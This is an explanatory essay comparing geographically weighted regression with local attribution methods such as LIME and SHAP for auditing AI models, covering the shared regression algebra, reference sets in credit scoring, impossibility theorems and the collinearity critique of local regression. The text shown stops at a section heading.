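# What the critique of geographically weighted regression implies for auditing AI models with local attributions

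## Coefficients that vary by place and attributions that vary by case

Geographically weighted regression (GWR) fits a separate regression at every location in a study area, giving nearby observations more weight than distant ones. Geographers use it to find out whether a relationship, such as the one between income and crime, is stronger in some places than in others. Local attribution methods produce similar output for AI models. For each decision, they return one number per input as a measure of how much that input contributed. An auditor can treat these numbers as evidence of how the model behaves. Statisticians have argued for two decades over when to believe GWR's coefficients, and people who rely on attributions face some of the same problems.

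### Slopes that change

Linear regression describes an outcome as the sum of a constant, each input variable multiplied by its own coefficient, and an error term for whatever the inputs leave out. A variable's coefficient, or slope, is the average change in the outcome when that variable rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. Brunsdon, Fotheringham and Charlton (1996), in *Geographically Weighted Regression*, describe a slope as a "rate of change" and illustrate it with house prices, where one slope gives the value of an extra square metre of garden and another the value of an extra bedroom.

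Ordinary regression has one slope per variable for the whole data set, so an extra bedroom adds the same amount to the price of every house. Brunsdon and colleagues point out that this may be wrong. Families with children may pay well for another bedroom, while single people and elderly couples may not want the space.

A varying-coefficient model relaxes the restriction. It keeps the sum but makes each slope a function of some further variable, U:

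outcome = a₀(U) + a₁(U)·x₁ + a₂(U)·x₂ + … + error

At any fixed value of U this is an ordinary linear regression, but the slopes change with U. Fan and Zhang (2008), in *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models*, credit the idea to Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991). Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) extended it. In economics, U might be a country's stage of development, because the factors associated with fast growth may differ between poor and rich countries. In a study of infant mortality in China, U is calendar time, since few people would expect the causes of infant death to have carried the same weight in every decade after 1949. Fan and Zhang (1999), in *Statistical Estimation in Varying Coefficient Models*, used two years of daily records from Hong Kong to study how the link between air pollution and hospital admissions changed over time.

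A statistician estimates the slopes at one value of U by fitting a regression to the observations with nearby values of U, giving the closest ones the most weight. Repeating this at many values of U produces a curve for each slope.

### Geographically weighted regression

GWR is the case in which U is a position on the map. Brunsdon, Fotheringham and Charlton developed it at Newcastle University, partly because they were dissatisfied with existing methods. The best-known alternative, Emilio Casetti's 1972 expansion method, made each slope a simple function of the map coordinates, so it could capture little beyond a broad regional trend. The three had also tried moving a square window, seven grid cells on a side, across part of northeast Scotland and fitting a regression inside it at each position. The slope linking population density to elevation ranged from −1.26 to 0.75 and varied far too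 irregularly for a trend surface to capture. But an estimate from this method can jump when a single observation enters or leaves the window. GWR replaces the window's hard edge with weights that decrease gradually with distance.

The origin of GWR is open to some argument. Lambert (2021), in *Old and New Approaches for Spatially Varying Coefficient Models*, credits the method to a 1988 paper by Cleveland and Devlin on locally weighted regression. Brunsdon and colleagues also cite that paper, and say the two methods differ in what counts as near. Locally weighted regression treats two observations as near each other if their input values are similar, while GWR treats them as near if they are geographically close. Both meanings are also used with AI models, where "near" usually refers to similar input values.

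The kernel is the rule that turns distance into weight, and the bandwidth sets how far the weights reach. One common kernel, the bisquare, gives full weight at the location and tapers to zero at the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 2 km, a house 1 km away gets a weight of 0.56.

Suppose a straight road is 10 km long, with house sales spread evenly along it. In the western half, where families live, an extra bedroom adds £30,000 to the price. In the eastern half it adds £5,000. The mix of small and large houses is the same throughout. An ordinary regression on all the sales gives a slope of £17,500 per bedroom, which is wrong for every house. Ignoring random error in the prices, GWR with a bisquare kernel gives the slopes below.

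| Place on the road | Value of a bedroom, 2 km bandwidth | Value of a bedroom, 20 km bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Western end | £30,000 | £19,200 |
| 1 km west of the middle | £27,400 | £17,800 |
| Middle | £17,500 | £17,500 |
| 1 km east of the middle | £7,600 | £17,200 |
| Eastern end | £5,000 | £15,800 |

Each of these figures is a local coefficient, a slope estimated for one place from nearby, weighted observations. Shading every place according to its figure produces a map of local coefficients. The two columns come from the same sales but would make very different maps. The narrow bandwidth is clearly better here, but only because the example has no noise. With real prices, a narrow bandwidth makes each estimate more uncertain because it rests on few sales. *The Geographically Weighted Regression Framework* (Sachdeva and Fotheringham, 2020) describes the choice of bandwidth as a trade-off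 between this uncertainty and the bias from using data from places where the relationship is different. Analysts can set the bandwidth as a distance or as a number of nearest neighbours, and they normally use a statistical criterion to choose the value. A later version, multiscale GWR (MGWR), has a separate bandwidth for each variable.

Brunsdon and colleagues tried the method on car ownership in Tyne and Wear, the county around Newcastle, using ward figures from the 1991 census. Their explanatory variables were male unemployment and the share of households headed by someone in a professional or managerial job (social class I in the census). The ordinary regression fitted well, and each extra percentage point of class I households went with 1.88 more cars per hundred households. The local slopes for class I ranged from below zero to above 4.5, with high values towards the coast and in a band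 near the county's southern edge. They suggested that well-off households buy more cars where the light railway, which centres on Newcastle, serves them poorly.

Most analysts use maps of GWR coefficients to look for places where a relationship is unusually strong, weak or reversed, and then look for a local reason. Brunsdon and colleagues presented GWR as an exploratory tool for noticing things worth following up. Lambert reports that some critics think it should be used only for that.

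In the same case study, the unemployment slope also had a pattern on the map. It was less negative in the urban core and in a band across the south, and the three could not immediately see why. They then repeatedly shuffled the wards' data at random among the locations and refitted the model, to find out how much the slopes would vary if place made no difference. The social class slope varied more than it usually did with shuffled data (a p-value of 0.04). For unemployment the p-value was 0.96, meaning that nearly every shuffle gave at least as much variation as the real map, so the pattern may have been due to chance.

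### Local attributions

A credit-scoring model made of hundreds of decision trees has no single slope for income. An extra £1,000 a year might change one applicant's score a great deal and another's not at all. A local attribution is a set of numbers that assigns the model's output for one case to that case's features, which are input variables such as income or the number of open accounts. Of the many ways to compute a local attribution, three recur throughout the literature.

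The gradient, the attribution closest to an ordinary slope, measures how fast the model's output changes when one feature of the case changes by a tiny amount and the rest stay fixed. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed it as an explanation for single predictions in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Its sign shows whether raising the feature would raise or lower the predicted probability, and its size shows how strongly. One of their examples is a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species of iris. The gradients indicate that flowers of one species are not *versicolor* because their petals are too small, and flowers of the other because their petals are too large. A single importance score for petal size would have hidden this difference in direction.

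*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which uses a wider neighbourhood. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. This linear model is called a surrogate, and its coefficients are the attribution. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The surrogate only has to match the model near the case, and Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature can matter there without mattering much overall, or the reverse.

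They also showed that local attributions can reveal a problem that a classifier's accuracy does not. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

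In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) describe how SHAP divides the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, called the base value, among the features. SHAP uses the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's rule for splitting a team's winnings fairly among its members. It adds features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the expected prediction, and averages the credits over every possible order. The base value and the attributions add up exactly to the prediction. Li (2025), in *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis*, notes that the AI platforms of Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all use SHAP, and that tens of thousands of papers build on it.

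Some geographers now map SHAP values, and Li also warns them against reading these values as GWR coefficients. A coefficient is a slope, which is a rate, while a SHAP value is an amount that depends on how the case compares with the average. In a linear credit model where each point on an applicant's debt-to-income ratio lowers the score by 2, an applicant whose ratio is 5 points below average gets a SHAP value of +10 for debt, even though the slope is negative for every applicant.

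### The reference set

The average depends on the reference set, the data SHAP uses in place of features that have not yet been added. These data also determine the base value. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much the choice of reference set can matter. Merrick and Taly trained a model on data from Lending Club, an American online lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. They then chose an applicant whom the model would have refused despite a high income. The applicant's risk score was 0.28.

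This person's extra risk relative to all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, came mostly from the number of recently opened accounts, which contributed 0.10. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. Merrick and Taly then kept the model and the applicant the same but changed the reference set to the applicants whom the model would have accepted, whose average score was 0.05. Recent accounts still contributed most, at 0.11, but credit score and income now contributed 0.02 each and the debt-to-income ratio 0.03. Each set of attributions explains the applicant's score relative to a different group, and Merrick and Taly argue that it is more apt to compare a refused applicant with accepted ones.

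### Attribution audits

An attribution audit examines a model's behaviour using attributions as evidence. Suppose the refused applicant complains to a regulator, who asks the lender why the model refused this person and whether it treats two groups of applicants alike.

One attribution may be enough for the first question, provided the auditor states the reference set, but the second requires many. Suppose the auditor computes SHAP values for several thousand applicants and finds that the debt ratio adds 0.03 to the average risk score in one group and 0.01 in the other. A linear model with the same slope for everybody would produce these averages if the first group's average debt ratio were three times as far above the reference average as the second group's. The difference between the averages therefore doesn't establish that the model gives debt more weight in the first group.

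US law on the second question changed recently. Under the theory of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. According to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Venable, the federal consumer finance regulator effectively removed that theory from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act with a final rule on April 22, 2026. State laws still contain it, so for now the regulator in the example is more likely to work for a state. *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, from the law firm Steptoe, cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender that rested partly on AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

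The auditor with two averages and the geographer with a map of unemployment slopes are in much the same position. Each has numbers that differ and can think of a plausible explanation. The value of a bedroom really did change halfway along the imaginary road, but only because the example stipulated it. When coefficients vary by place or attributions vary by case, what justifies treating the variation as a fact about the world or the model?

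## Where local attribution and local regression are the same calculation

GWR, LIME and one version of SHAP solve the same equation. They differ in what goes into it, and those differences determine how much of the argument over GWR applies to an attribution audit.

### The equation

GWR estimates the coefficients at place i with the formula

b(i) = (X′W(i)X)⁻¹ X′W(i)y

*GWmodel* (Gollini, Lu and colleagues, 2013), a software guide that two of GWR's inventors helped to write, defines each term. X is a table with one row per observation, one column per input and a column of ones for the constant. The column y holds the outcomes. W(i) is a square table with the kernel's weights for place i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The prime mark means that a table's rows and columns are swapped.

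X′W(i)y measures how the inputs move with the outcome near i. X′W(i)X measures how much each input varies there and how closely the inputs move together. Multiplying X′W(i)y by the inverse of X′W(i)X is the matrix version of division, and it separates the effect of one input from the effects of the others. With a single input, the slope is the weighted covariance of input and outcome divided by the weighted variance of the input.

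Suppose a two-bedroom house at a given spot sold for £200,000, a three-bedroom house 1 km away for £230,000, and a four-bedroom house 1.5 km away for £240,000. An unweighted regression gives a slope of £20,000 per bedroom. A bisquare kernel with a 2 km bandwidth weights the sales at 1, 0.56 and 0.19, which raises the slope to about £23,200 because the two nearest houses count for more.

### LIME and Kernel SHAP

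LIME does this arithmetic on data that it makes up. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the simple model g that minimises the sum, over all altered copies z of a case, of

π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

plus a penalty for complexity. Here f(z) is the AI model's output for the copy, and the weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ does the job of a bandwidth. When g is linear and there is no penalty, the solution is the GWR formula again. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, write it as (Z′WZ)⁻¹Z′Wy, where Z describes the copies and y holds the model's outputs for them. The standard software does add a small penalty, but with its default of 5,000 copies they find virtually no difference in the result.

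The calculation would be the same if the three house sales were copies of a loan applicant and the prices were the model's scores.

Lundberg and Lee showed that the same regression produces SHAP values if the weights are right. In their version, Kernel SHAP, each row of X is a string of ones and zeros recording which features keep the applicant's own values. The outcome for that row is the model's average output when the reference set supplies the other features. With M features, a row containing k ones gets the weight

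(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. For a model with four features, rows with one or three ones get a weight of 0.25 and rows with two get 0.125. The rows with no ones or all ones get infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the base value and the actual prediction exactly.

A model with two features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the base value is 0.10. Adding the applicant's income alone raises the average output to 0.14, adding debt alone raises it to 0.20, and adding both gives the applicant's score of 0.30. Shapley's rule averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added, so income gets (0.04 + 0.10)/2 = 0.07 and debt gets (0.10 + 0.16)/2 = 0.13. The regression finds the two numbers that add up to 0.20 and lie as close as possible to 0.04 and 0.10. Those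 fall short of 0.20 by 0.06, and least squares splits the shortfall equally, adding 0.03 to each, which again gives 0.07 and 0.13.

| | Rows of X | Outcomes y | Rows with the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWR | Observed places | Observed outcomes | The nearest places |
| LIME | Altered copies of one case | Model outputs | The copies most like the case |
| Kernel SHAP | Sets of features that keep the case's values | Average model outputs | Sets with very few or nearly all of the features |

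Unlike the other methods, Kernel SHAP uses weights that do not fall with distance. A row that keeps only one of the applicant's four values counts as much as a row that keeps three.

Once the weights are fixed, so is everything that multiplies y in the formula, so each coefficient is a weighted sum of outcomes. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) uses this to analyse LIME, Shapley values and several other methods together, as different weighted sums of a model's outputs when some of its features are missing.

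### Eight methods and a theorem

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the comparison to eight attribution methods. Its framework, local function approximation, has three main parts: a class of simple models, a neighbourhood (a rule for generating altered versions of the case) and a loss (a score for how badly a simple model matches the complex one). The explanation is the simple model with the lowest average loss over the neighbourhood. All eight methods use linear models, so they differ only in neighbourhood and loss.

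| How the case changes | Methods | What the linear model has to match | Result when the AI model is itself linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the features | C-LIME, SmoothGrad, gradient | Outputs for C-LIME, slopes for the others | The slope |
| All features shrunk together towards zero | Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | Slopes | The slope times the feature's value |
| Some features set to zero | LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion | Outputs, or changes in output for Occlusion | The slope times the feature's value |

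Of these methods, C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features, is the most similar to GWR, because it fits a line to the model's outputs at nearby points and returns a slope in the original units. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and its result approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. Han and colleagues do not count ordinary LIME as true function approximation when its surrogate takes only ones and zeros as inputs but the model takes continuous values.

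They then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class can achieve over the whole range of inputs. However accurate an explanation is on its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same case on which its worst error is at least d. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation's error is largest and use the straight line from the case to that input as the new neighbourhood.

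Suppose a model computes f(x) = x² for inputs from −3 to 3 and the case is x = 1. The gradient there gives the tangent line 2x − 1, which is off by at most 0.01 within 0.1 of the case. The straight line with the smallest maximum error over the whole range is flat, at a height of 4.5, and is off by as much as 4.5. The tangent must therefore be off by at least 4.5 somewhere in the range, and its error reaches 16 at x = −3.

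The theorem shows that no explanation of a decision is best for all purposes, so anyone who calls one method more faithful than another has to specify the neighbourhood. There can still be a best method for a neighbourhood that the auditor has specified, and the theorem rules nothing out when the model belongs to the simple class, because d is then zero. It is also a worst-case result. The neighbourhood where an explanation does badly may include inputs that no applicant will ever have, and the theorem doesn't show how quickly the explanation gets worse as the neighbourhood expands to reach them.

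An experiment by Han and colleagues is more worrying for auditors, because it shows that a company can strongly influence which attribution method scores best by choosing the test. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization life-expectancy data, then changed the features that each method had ranked as unimportant. If the ranking is good, this should barely affect the prediction. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion and the two methods that shrink the inputs did best when those features were set to zero, but SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when random noise was added instead.

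### What an auditor can do that a geographer cannot

Not every criticism of GWR applies to attributions, despite the shared algebra, because the two differ in four ways: model outputs need not contain noise, the auditor designs the data, the target is a model, and a SHAP value is not a slope.

Two identical houses on the same street can sell for different amounts, so a new batch of sales would give GWR different coefficients. A deterministic credit model always returns the same score for the same inputs, so LIME's coefficients vary between runs only because the software draws different copies. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any model with bounded outputs, the unpenalised coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows, although a very narrow kernel can require an enormous number. An auditor with enough computing time can draw 50,000 copies instead of 5,000, while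 a geographer can't order more house sales. But more copies don't make a curved model any closer to linear. The coefficients may converge to those of a line that fits the model badly, so a small margin of error around a LIME coefficient is no evidence that the surrogate resembles the model.

A geographer also cannot choose the inputs. If large houses stand mainly in rich districts, size and income rise together in X and the regression cannot easily separate their effects. LIME's default method for tabular data draws each feature of a copy independently, and Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even a strong correlation in the training data therefore disappears in the copies. The auditor can thus avoid the collinearity that affects GWR, at least in the surrogate's own regression. However, some copies then describe people who could not exist, and correlated training data may already have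 shaped the model itself. SHAP also lets the auditor choose whether to treat features as independent. Lin and colleagues compare replacing missing features with fixed values, with draws from the data as a whole, and with draws from cases that match on the features still present, which is the only one of the three methods that keeps the correlations.

GWR coefficients estimate a relationship in the world, whereas an attribution describes a model, which may be wrong about the world. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a well-known model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, probably because these patients received the quickest treatment. An attribution showing that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk would describe the model correctly but would be dangerous as medical advice. The narrower target makes an attribution easier to audit, because an auditor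 can change the asthma entry, run the model again and see directly how the prediction changes. A GWR coefficient for bedrooms can't be checked this way, because nobody can add a bedroom to every house and rerun the housing market.

The two targets are easiest to confuse on a map. In *Geo-SMILE*, Mohammadi and Aslansefat (2026) fit weighted linear surrogates to models that predict crime in Hull, house prices in Seattle and ride-hailing demand in Chicago. One set of surrogates describes how predictions change when ordinary features are reset to typical values, and another describes how they change when places are moved to different coordinates. The surrogates account for 84% to 99% of the variation in the models' responses to changes not used in the fitting. That is good evidence about the three models, but it cannot show whether a feature matters for crime in Hull. Mohammadi and Aslansefat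 warn that unstable coefficients can look like meaningful geographic patterns on a map.

### Contributions and slopes

The remaining difference is that SHAP values and gradients measure different quantities. Take the model f(x) = x² again, now with inputs of any size, and let the reference set follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average of x² is 1. Since the model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the whole gap between the output and the average, x² − 1. The gradient is 2x.

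| Case | Output | Gradient | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −2 | 4 | −4 | 3 |
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

At x = 1 the slope of the output is 2 and the SHAP value is zero. Both are correct, and the SHAP value is zero because the output at that point equals the reference average. At x = 0.5 the slope and the SHAP value have opposite signs.

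The SHAP value also depends on how the model behaves far from the case. If the model added 1 to its output whenever x was negative, the reference average would rise to 1.5 and the SHAP value at x = 1 would fall to −0.5, even though the model's behaviour near x = 1 would be unchanged.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about this weakness. It covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a reference average, and which treat each feature separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. If the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as moderately large neural networks, no way of using these attributions to tell whether raising a feature raises the output can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. The guarantee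 has to hold for every model in the class, so SHAP may still give the right direction for many actual models, but the paper also reports failures in tests on eight standard data sets.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example of this misreading from a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. They recommend that users define their question and then answer it by querying the model repeatedly.

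LIME's coefficients are not always slopes either. By default, LIME sorts each feature's values into four bins. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, for a linear model, this version returns the slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's average value in the case's own bin and its average across the other bins. In one of their experiments, the case sat in the middle of evenly spread data, and switching from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero even though the linear model stayed the same.

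Slopes can be estimated from contributions. Li's GeoShapley, a version of SHAP for spatial models, isolates the part of a feature's contribution that depends on location and estimates how fast that part changes as the feature changes. This rate is comparable to a GWR coefficient. Criticisms of GWR that concern varying slopes apply to SHAP values only after this extra step.

### Explanations as statistics

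Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that confusions of this kind come from a mistaken idea of what an explanation is. They call an attribution a statistic of a function because it reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, given a case and a reference distribution, much as the mean summarizes a large data set. On this view, calling an attribution an "explanation" overstates what it provides. They consider a statistic useful only if it has an interpretation, meaning a clear link to some question that people ask in ordinary language. Error rates have one, and so do counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the model to decide differently.

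Bordt and colleagues think most feature attributions fail this test. The methods are all presented as showing which features were important, but they often give very different answers for the same prediction, so they can't all formalize the same idea. The researchers expect people to misuse them, since scientists regularly draw wrong conclusions even from p-values, which have a precise interpretation.

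SHAP has a better defence than this allows, and part of it comes from Bordt and colleagues. They accept that a formula can be given an interpretation by listing the properties that any version of an idea should have and proving that only one formula has them all. Lundberg and Lee offer such a proof. They require that attributions add up to the prediction, that a missing feature gets zero, and that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows. Only Shapley's rule satisfies all three. Disagreement between methods doesn't refute this defence, since the mean and the median of a set of incomes also differ and both are meaningful. Han and colleagues' framework also supports the defence by tracing the disagreements to differences in neighbourhood and loss.

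The defence answers the blanket claim that attributions lack an interpretation, but it supports only a narrow reading of SHAP values, as shares of the gap between one output and a stated average. The proof applies only after somebody has decided how to fill in missing features, and its three conditions do not determine that choice. The conditions also allow a SHAP value of zero for a feature whose increase would raise the output, as at x = 1. "Importance" is a much looser idea, and most people who ask about it probably want to know what would happen if the feature were different.

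SHAP can divide the gap between the refused loan applicant's score and the accepted applicants' average score among the input features. To learn whether a lower debt ratio would have secured the loan, the auditor would need to rerun the model with that ratio. If the regulator wants to know whether the model is fair to two groups, Bordt and colleagues would have the auditor compute a fairness measure directly instead of inferring one from attributions.

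## Collinearity in local regressions: the critique, the replies and the remedies

The longest-running dispute over GWR concerns collinearity, a strong linear dependence among the inputs. Collinearity makes any regression less reliable, and it can occur in a local regression even when it is absent from the data set as a whole. The dispute began in 2005 with a map on which smoking appeared to protect men in parts of the American Midwest from bladder cancer. Researchers still disagree about how often GWR produces such maps, but they largely agree on how to guard against them.

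### How collinearity affects a pair of slopes

Suppose an extra bedroom adds £20,000 to the price of a house in some town, and an extra bathroom adds £10,000. Houses with more bedrooms nearly always have more bathrooms. The sales show clearly that one more of each goes with an extra £30,000, but only the few houses with an unusual mix of rooms provide evidence about how to split that sum. A split of £35,000 for the bedroom and −£5,000 for the bathroom fits most of the sales as well as the true one does, and a few odd prices could move the regression's estimates towards it.

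For two inputs with correlation r, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the variance of each estimated slope is

(σ²/n) · 1/(1 − r²)

where n is the number of observations and σ² is the variance of the error term. The second factor is the variance inflation factor (VIF). It equals 1 when the inputs are uncorrelated and grows without limit as r approaches 1. With more than two inputs, statisticians replace r² with the share of one input's variance that the other inputs jointly explain.

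The two estimates also have a correlation of −r, so when the inputs are positively correlated, overestimating one slope tends to go with underestimating the other. The sum of the slopes stays fairly well determined, with a variance proportional to 1/(1 + r), but the variance of their difference is proportional to 1/(1 − r).

| Correlation between inputs | VIF | Standard error multiplied by | Variance of the difference relative to the sum |
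|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 1.53 | 1.24 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 39 |

Most analysts would ignore a VIF of 1.53, since a common warning level is 10. Collinearity affects predictions much less than slopes, because most houses have the usual mix of rooms and their predicted prices depend mainly on the sum of the slopes. A model can therefore predict prices well even when its slopes are badly wrong.

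### Collinearity inside a window

In a hypothetical town, household income rises steadily from west to east along a 10 km road, and plot size rises steadily with distance from the town centre, which is at the road's midpoint. Over the whole road the two are uncorrelated, because plots get smaller as income rises in the western half and larger as it rises in the eastern half. Within each half, however, the correlation is −1 in the west and +1 in the east. If a window lies entirely in one half, the matrix X′W(i)X has no inverse, and GWR cannot separate the effects of income and plot size.

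Many real inputs cluster on the map, so a small window may contain only similar values. An input that barely varies inside the window is also hard to distinguish from the regression's constant term. If almost every house in the window has three bedrooms, the local sales contain almost no information about what a bedroom is worth. Gollini and colleagues point out that local VIFs and pairwise correlations cannot detect collinearity with the constant term, and they recommend the local condition number partly for that reason.

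To compute the condition number, the analyst multiplies each row of X by the square root of its kernel weight, rescales the columns to equal length, and divides the largest singular value of the result by the smallest. Singular values measure how much the data vary along different combinations of the inputs, so a high ratio means that some combination hardly varies. The usual warning levels are 10 and 30.

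These levels are more lenient than they look. For two inputs standardised within the window, the condition number is the square root of (1 + r)/(1 − r), which is only 6.2 at r = 0.95. It reaches 10 when r is about 0.98 and the VIF is about 25. A window can pass the stricter check with standard errors about five times what they would be with uncorrelated inputs.

Some researchers compute the condition number from eigenvalues instead of singular values, which gives its square. *An Adapted Geographically Weighted Lasso(Ada-GWL) model for estimating metro ridership* (2019) reports a condition number of 32.5 for the Shenzhen metro data as a whole and more than 1,000 at every station. Its warning levels of 100 and 1,000 suggest that these are squared values, in which case 1,000 corresponds to about 32 on the scale used here.

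Local collinearity depends heavily on the size of the window. In *Living with Collinearity in Local Regression Models*, Brunsdon and Charlton, two of GWR's inventors, and their colleague Harris study voter turnout in 323 Dublin districts using eight census inputs. For three of these inputs, the table gives the number of districts where the local VIF exceeded 10.

| Nearest districts in the window | Unemployment | Renting from the local authority | Moved in the past year |
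|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 108 | 62 | 74 |
| 50 | 35 | 19 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 275 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The definition of distance also matters, largely because it changes the bandwidth that the software selects. In *Distance metric choice can both reduce and induce collinearity*, Comber, Chi and colleagues (2020) studied the prices of 558 houses in Hanoi. Their nine inputs did not appear seriously collinear, with a condition number of 17.6 and no correlation above 0.53. They fitted GWR 800 times with different definitions of distance. Depending on the definition, between 1.8% and 99.1% of the local regressions had a condition number above 30. The local regressions used the 176 nearest houses in the best case and only 32 in the worst. The definition that gave the best result has no obvious geographic meaning, and Comber and colleagues warn against choosing one merely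 to reduce collinearity. Taken to its extreme, choosing a distance this way would place all the houses at the same distance from one another, which would make GWR the same as ordinary regression.

### Smoking and bladder cancer

Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf (2005), in *Multicollinearity and correlation among local regression coefficients in geographically weighted regression*, modelled white men's death rate from bladder cancer between 1970 and 1994 in 508 areas of the United States. Their two inputs were the death rate from lung cancer, as a proxy for smoking, and the logarithm of population density, as a proxy for differences between urban and rural life. Earlier research had led them to expect positive slopes for both.

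The ordinary regression gave positive slopes, 0.030 for smoking and 0.269 for density, both clearly different from zero. The correlation between the inputs was 0.59, so the VIF was 1.53. The model accounted for 25% of the variation in death rates (R squared = 0.25).

GWR with a window of the 75 nearest areas fitted the data much better, raising R squared to 0.73. Both local slopes also showed statistically significant variation in a Monte Carlo test, which shuffles the data among locations as in the Tyne and Wear study.

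But the slopes on the two maps were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.85. In the West and Northeast, smoking had a positive slope and density a negative one. In Oklahoma and parts of the Midwest the signs were reversed, as if smoking protected men there from a disease it is well known to cause. Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf asked whether this pattern was real or an artefact of the method, and warned that reading the maps literally would be a serious mistake.

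The rise in R squared is weak evidence that the slopes are accurate. GWR estimated three coefficients at each of 508 places, or 1,524 coefficients from 508 observations, although neighbouring estimates are similar because their windows overlap. A good fit also depends mainly on the combined effect of the two inputs, not on how that effect is split between them.

The heterogeneity test has a different weakness. Shuffling the data breaks up clusters of similar areas, so the shuffled windows are on average about as collinear as the whole country. If the real windows are more collinear than that, their slopes will vary more than those from the shuffled windows, even when the true relationship is the same everywhere.

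Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf found evidence that the windows were worse. At each location, they computed the correlation that sampling error alone would produce between the two estimates. This correlation was −0.59 in the ordinary regression but stronger than −0.75 in the local regressions for many areas of the Midwest and Northeast. Widening the window did not help, as the correlation between the two maps became slightly more negative, reaching about −0.88 when the window contained 220 areas.

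### Constant slopes in Georgia

Nobody knows the true local slopes for bladder cancer, so Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf then simulated data with known slopes for Georgia's 159 counties. The two inputs were map patterns derived from a table of which counties border each other, and these patterns are uncorrelated by construction. The outcome in each county was the sum of 1, the two inputs and an error with no spatial pattern, so the true intercept and both true slopes were 1 in every county.

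GWR should have estimated the same two slopes in every county, but the two sets of estimates had a correlation of −0.34 with one pair of inputs and −0.84 with another. This correlation strengthened quickly when Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf made the inputs correlated. For the first pair, it reached −0.8 once the correlation between the inputs was 0.64. For the second, the estimates were almost perfectly negatively correlated as soon as the inputs' correlation passed 0.2. The main runs used a window of 143 counties, and windows of 40 and 159 gave similar results.

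The maps from one of these runs show how the mirror images arise. Where the two inputs had similar local patterns, GWR assigned their shared effect to one of them and shifted the slope of the other in the opposite direction. A second experiment supported this explanation, because the more positively the inputs were correlated inside a window, the more negatively their estimated slopes were correlated, even though the inputs were uncorrelated across the state.

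In a third experiment, the error term also had a spatial pattern, as it would if the model omitted a spatially clustered cause of the outcome. The correlation between the estimated slopes varied erratically between positive and negative values as the error pattern changed. In the worst case it was −0.91, and no county's pair of estimates matched the true values of 1 and 1. R squared tended to rise as the errors became more clustered, even though the slopes became less trustworthy.

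These experiments prove that GWR can produce opposed maps from constant slopes and uncorrelated inputs, but they are weaker evidence of how much damage this does. A correlation of −0.84 doesn't measure the size of the errors, and if all the estimates had fallen between 0.99 and 1.01, nobody would have been misled. Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf found that the estimates spread further from 1 as the inputs became more correlated, but they used only a few input patterns on a single small map. They recommended further controlled experiments with more inputs and with slopes that really vary.

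### The case for larger samples

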